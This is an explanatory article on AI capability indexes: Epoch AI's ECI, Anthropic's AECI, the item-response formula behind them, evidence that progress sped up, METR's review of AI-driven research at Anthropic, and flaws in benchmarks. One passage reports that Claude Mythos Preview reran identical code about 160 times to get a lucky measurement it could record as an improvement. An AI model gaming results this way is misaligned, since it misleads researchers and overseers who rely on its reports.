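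METR's measurements are poor for tasks this long, but a 280-fold error would be more than ten times as large as the uncertainty over GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2026, AI has done individual pieces of work that might have taken people years, including major mathematics. But a five-year horizon would require a model to succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert five years, and METR has published no evidence that any model comes close.

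## Combining many benchmarks into one index

METR's time horizon depends on one set of mostly software tasks, which are now almost too easy to measure the best models. A capability index combines the results of many tests, so its makers can add harder ones as the old ones become too easy. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record ECI score of 174 in November 2026.

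### How the index links different tests

A plain average of test scores would be misleading, because a model that took only easy tests would look better than one that took only hard ones. The ECI uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale:

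*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula in chess, with a benchmark in place of an opponent.

A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

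The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link them. Suppose three models have these made-up scores, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | – | 50% |

The old model's score of 73 percent on the easy test puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty under the formula. The middle model is 20 points above the easy test and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one. The new model scores 50 percent on the hard test, which puts it level with that test's difficulty and 20 points above the old model. The formula also predicts that the old model would score 12 percent on the hard test and the new model 95 percent on the easy one.

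With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not force newer or larger models to score higher.

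The index's units are arbitrary. Adding 50 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because percentage differences depend on the scale. GPT-5 scores 15 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this scale, but 46 percent higher on the one Ho and colleagues used, where the two models score 2.65 and 1.81. A gap of 20 points on Epoch AI's scale equals the progress between these two models, which took about 14 months.

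Index points are easier to interpret when converted to time horizons. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, 19 points more than GPT-5. At that rate, its time horizon would be 3.8 doublings above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 32 hours. METR measured about a working week, so the conversion has held up well so far. If it continues to hold, the one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues chose as their target corresponds to a score of about 181, only seven points above the record.

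### Is one number enough?

Ho and colleagues checked how well a single capability score for each model predicted its results on individual benchmarks. On average, the score accounted for 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The index also seems not to depend heavily on which benchmarks it includes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

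These figures are impressive partly because models improve over time. A 2026 model is better than a 2023 model at almost everything, so most tests will rank them in the same order. It is harder to distinguish two leading models from the same year using a single number.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two factors explained most of the variation between models. The larger is general capability, which the index roughly captures. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

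Models with almost equal index scores can therefore perform very differently on a particular kind of work. The table pairs models using data from Epoch AI, with time horizons from METR.

| Model | ECI score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 39 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 122 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 minutes |

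In both pairs, the Claude model has a horizon two to three times as long. The margins of error overlap, but the difference is in the direction Burnham's second factor would predict, since METR's tasks are mostly software. For an employer who wants a programmer, coding results are a better guide than the index.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90 percent acceleration. METR's time horizons showed a 40 percent acceleration from October 2024.

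Both estimates are rough. Only 17 models set a record in those four years, and the 90 percent interval for the index runs from a 1.3-fold to a 3.1-fold speed-up. A 40 percent acceleration is within that range, so the two measures don't contradict each other. But they aren't independent evidence, because both rely mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

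The method can also detect accelerations that never happened. Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which progress was perfectly steady, and their test detected a speed-up 38 percent of the time on average. When they simulated a real doubling in the rate of progress, the test usually detected it within two or three months. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

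The arrival of reasoning models is a plausible cause of the break. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the break. But two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September would pull the break earlier. Epoch AI later found that the data were best described by separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between them. It also reports that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

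Progress may have sped up again in 2026. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, the record score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 is above the trend for reasoning models but is only one data point.

Ho and colleagues also used the index to measure algorithmic efficiency, and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year. The figure ranged from no improvement to 50-fold depending on which family of models they used, so it adds little to earlier estimates.

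### Anthropic's index and the jump at Mythos Preview

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, capability should start to rise faster. Anthropic built its own version of the index, the AECI, partly to look for such an acceleration, and introduced it in April 2026 in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

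Scores rose faster in the lead-up to Mythos Preview, but how much faster depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

The second ratio deserves little weight, because the later line covers only two months and ends at a single model. Extending the earlier trend is a better way to judge the jump. When Anthropic did this for its next release, using a slope of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

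Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump. It interviewed the researchers who made the main advances, and they said AI had not helped much, though Anthropic did not publish the details. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions and found that each contribution was smaller than it first seemed. In one task, the model reran identical code in about 160 experiments to get a lucky measurement that it could record as an improvement.

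In an informal poll, however, Anthropic's technical employees estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly a 40-fold gain in productivity.

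Ryan Greenblatt disputed both numbers in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He models the pace of research as

*research speed = staff speed<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>*

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would speed up about 1.75-fold. Doubling the overall pace would take a 5.3-fold gain in staff speed rather than a 40-fold one. But he doubted that staff were four times as fast and guessed 1.55 times instead, which implies that overall progress was only about 20 percent faster.

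The answer depends on how much a shortage of computing power holds back research. Greenblatt considers an exponent of 0.3 for staff speed somewhat plausible. With that value, doubling progress would take a 21-fold gain, which is much closer to Anthropic's figure. Nobody has measured the exponent well, and the poll didn't define productivity precisely enough to settle what the fourfold gain meant.

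Greenblatt also criticised Anthropic's argument that any acceleration before April would be due to earlier models, not Mythos Preview. The argument is true but not reassuring, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

An index can show that progress has sped up but not why. METR looked for the cause by sending staff to Anthropic between August and October 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

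- Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
- AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.
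- AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, though METR was very unsure of this.

If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at only 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. AI would be adding much more than the 20 percent that Greenblatt's guess implied in the spring. Models improved in the meantime, so both estimates could be right.

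Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that AI could largely take over its own development within a year. He acknowledges that this is a naive extrapolation, and a doubling measured over one year is a weak basis for it.

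Counting lines of code is a poor substitute for an assessment of this kind. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Saturated and flawed tests

A test provides little information about a model that gets nearly everything right. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score on the AECI uncertain. A shortage of hard tests therefore limits an index, as it does METR's time horizons, although an index can use many more kinds of test.

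Perfect scores also cause a technical problem because, under the formula, only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score 100 percent. Epoch AI therefore treats any score above 99.9 percent as 99.9 percent. If a test with ARC-AGI's slope were the only evidence, that score would put a model 33 points above the test's difficulty. The gap would be 22 points if Epoch AI capped scores at 99 percent instead. Other tests reduce the cap's effect on the final score, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of cap still matters.

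Some tests also contain errors. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's latest reviews rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others provided too little information to judge. If a tenth of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90 percent, and the index will underestimate the model's ability.

Training toward well-known tests inflates the index, and so does publishing only the best results. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which helps with selective reporting but not with training toward tests. If developers put more effort into benchmarks each year, the index would rise faster than real ability, which could explain some of the acceleration since 2024.

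### Failures on easy questions

Under the index formula, a model's error rate on a test falls toward zero as the model's score rises above the test's difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, a model at 174 should score 99.5 percent on a test of difficulty 120. Real models can be less dependable than that. Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview getting simple things wrong. In one, an employee asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model confidently said that it does, then just as confidently said that it doesn't. It tested this only when the employee asked it to, and a single test showed that the first answer was right.

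In another example, the model reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. In a third, a user kept finding factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, even after asking it twice to check the facts. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the model's weaknesses, so they don't show how often it makes such mistakes. Later models may make fewer.

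Even rare mistakes matter when a job has many steps. If a model does each step correctly 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. A company might then need a person to check the model's work, even if the model scores high on the index.
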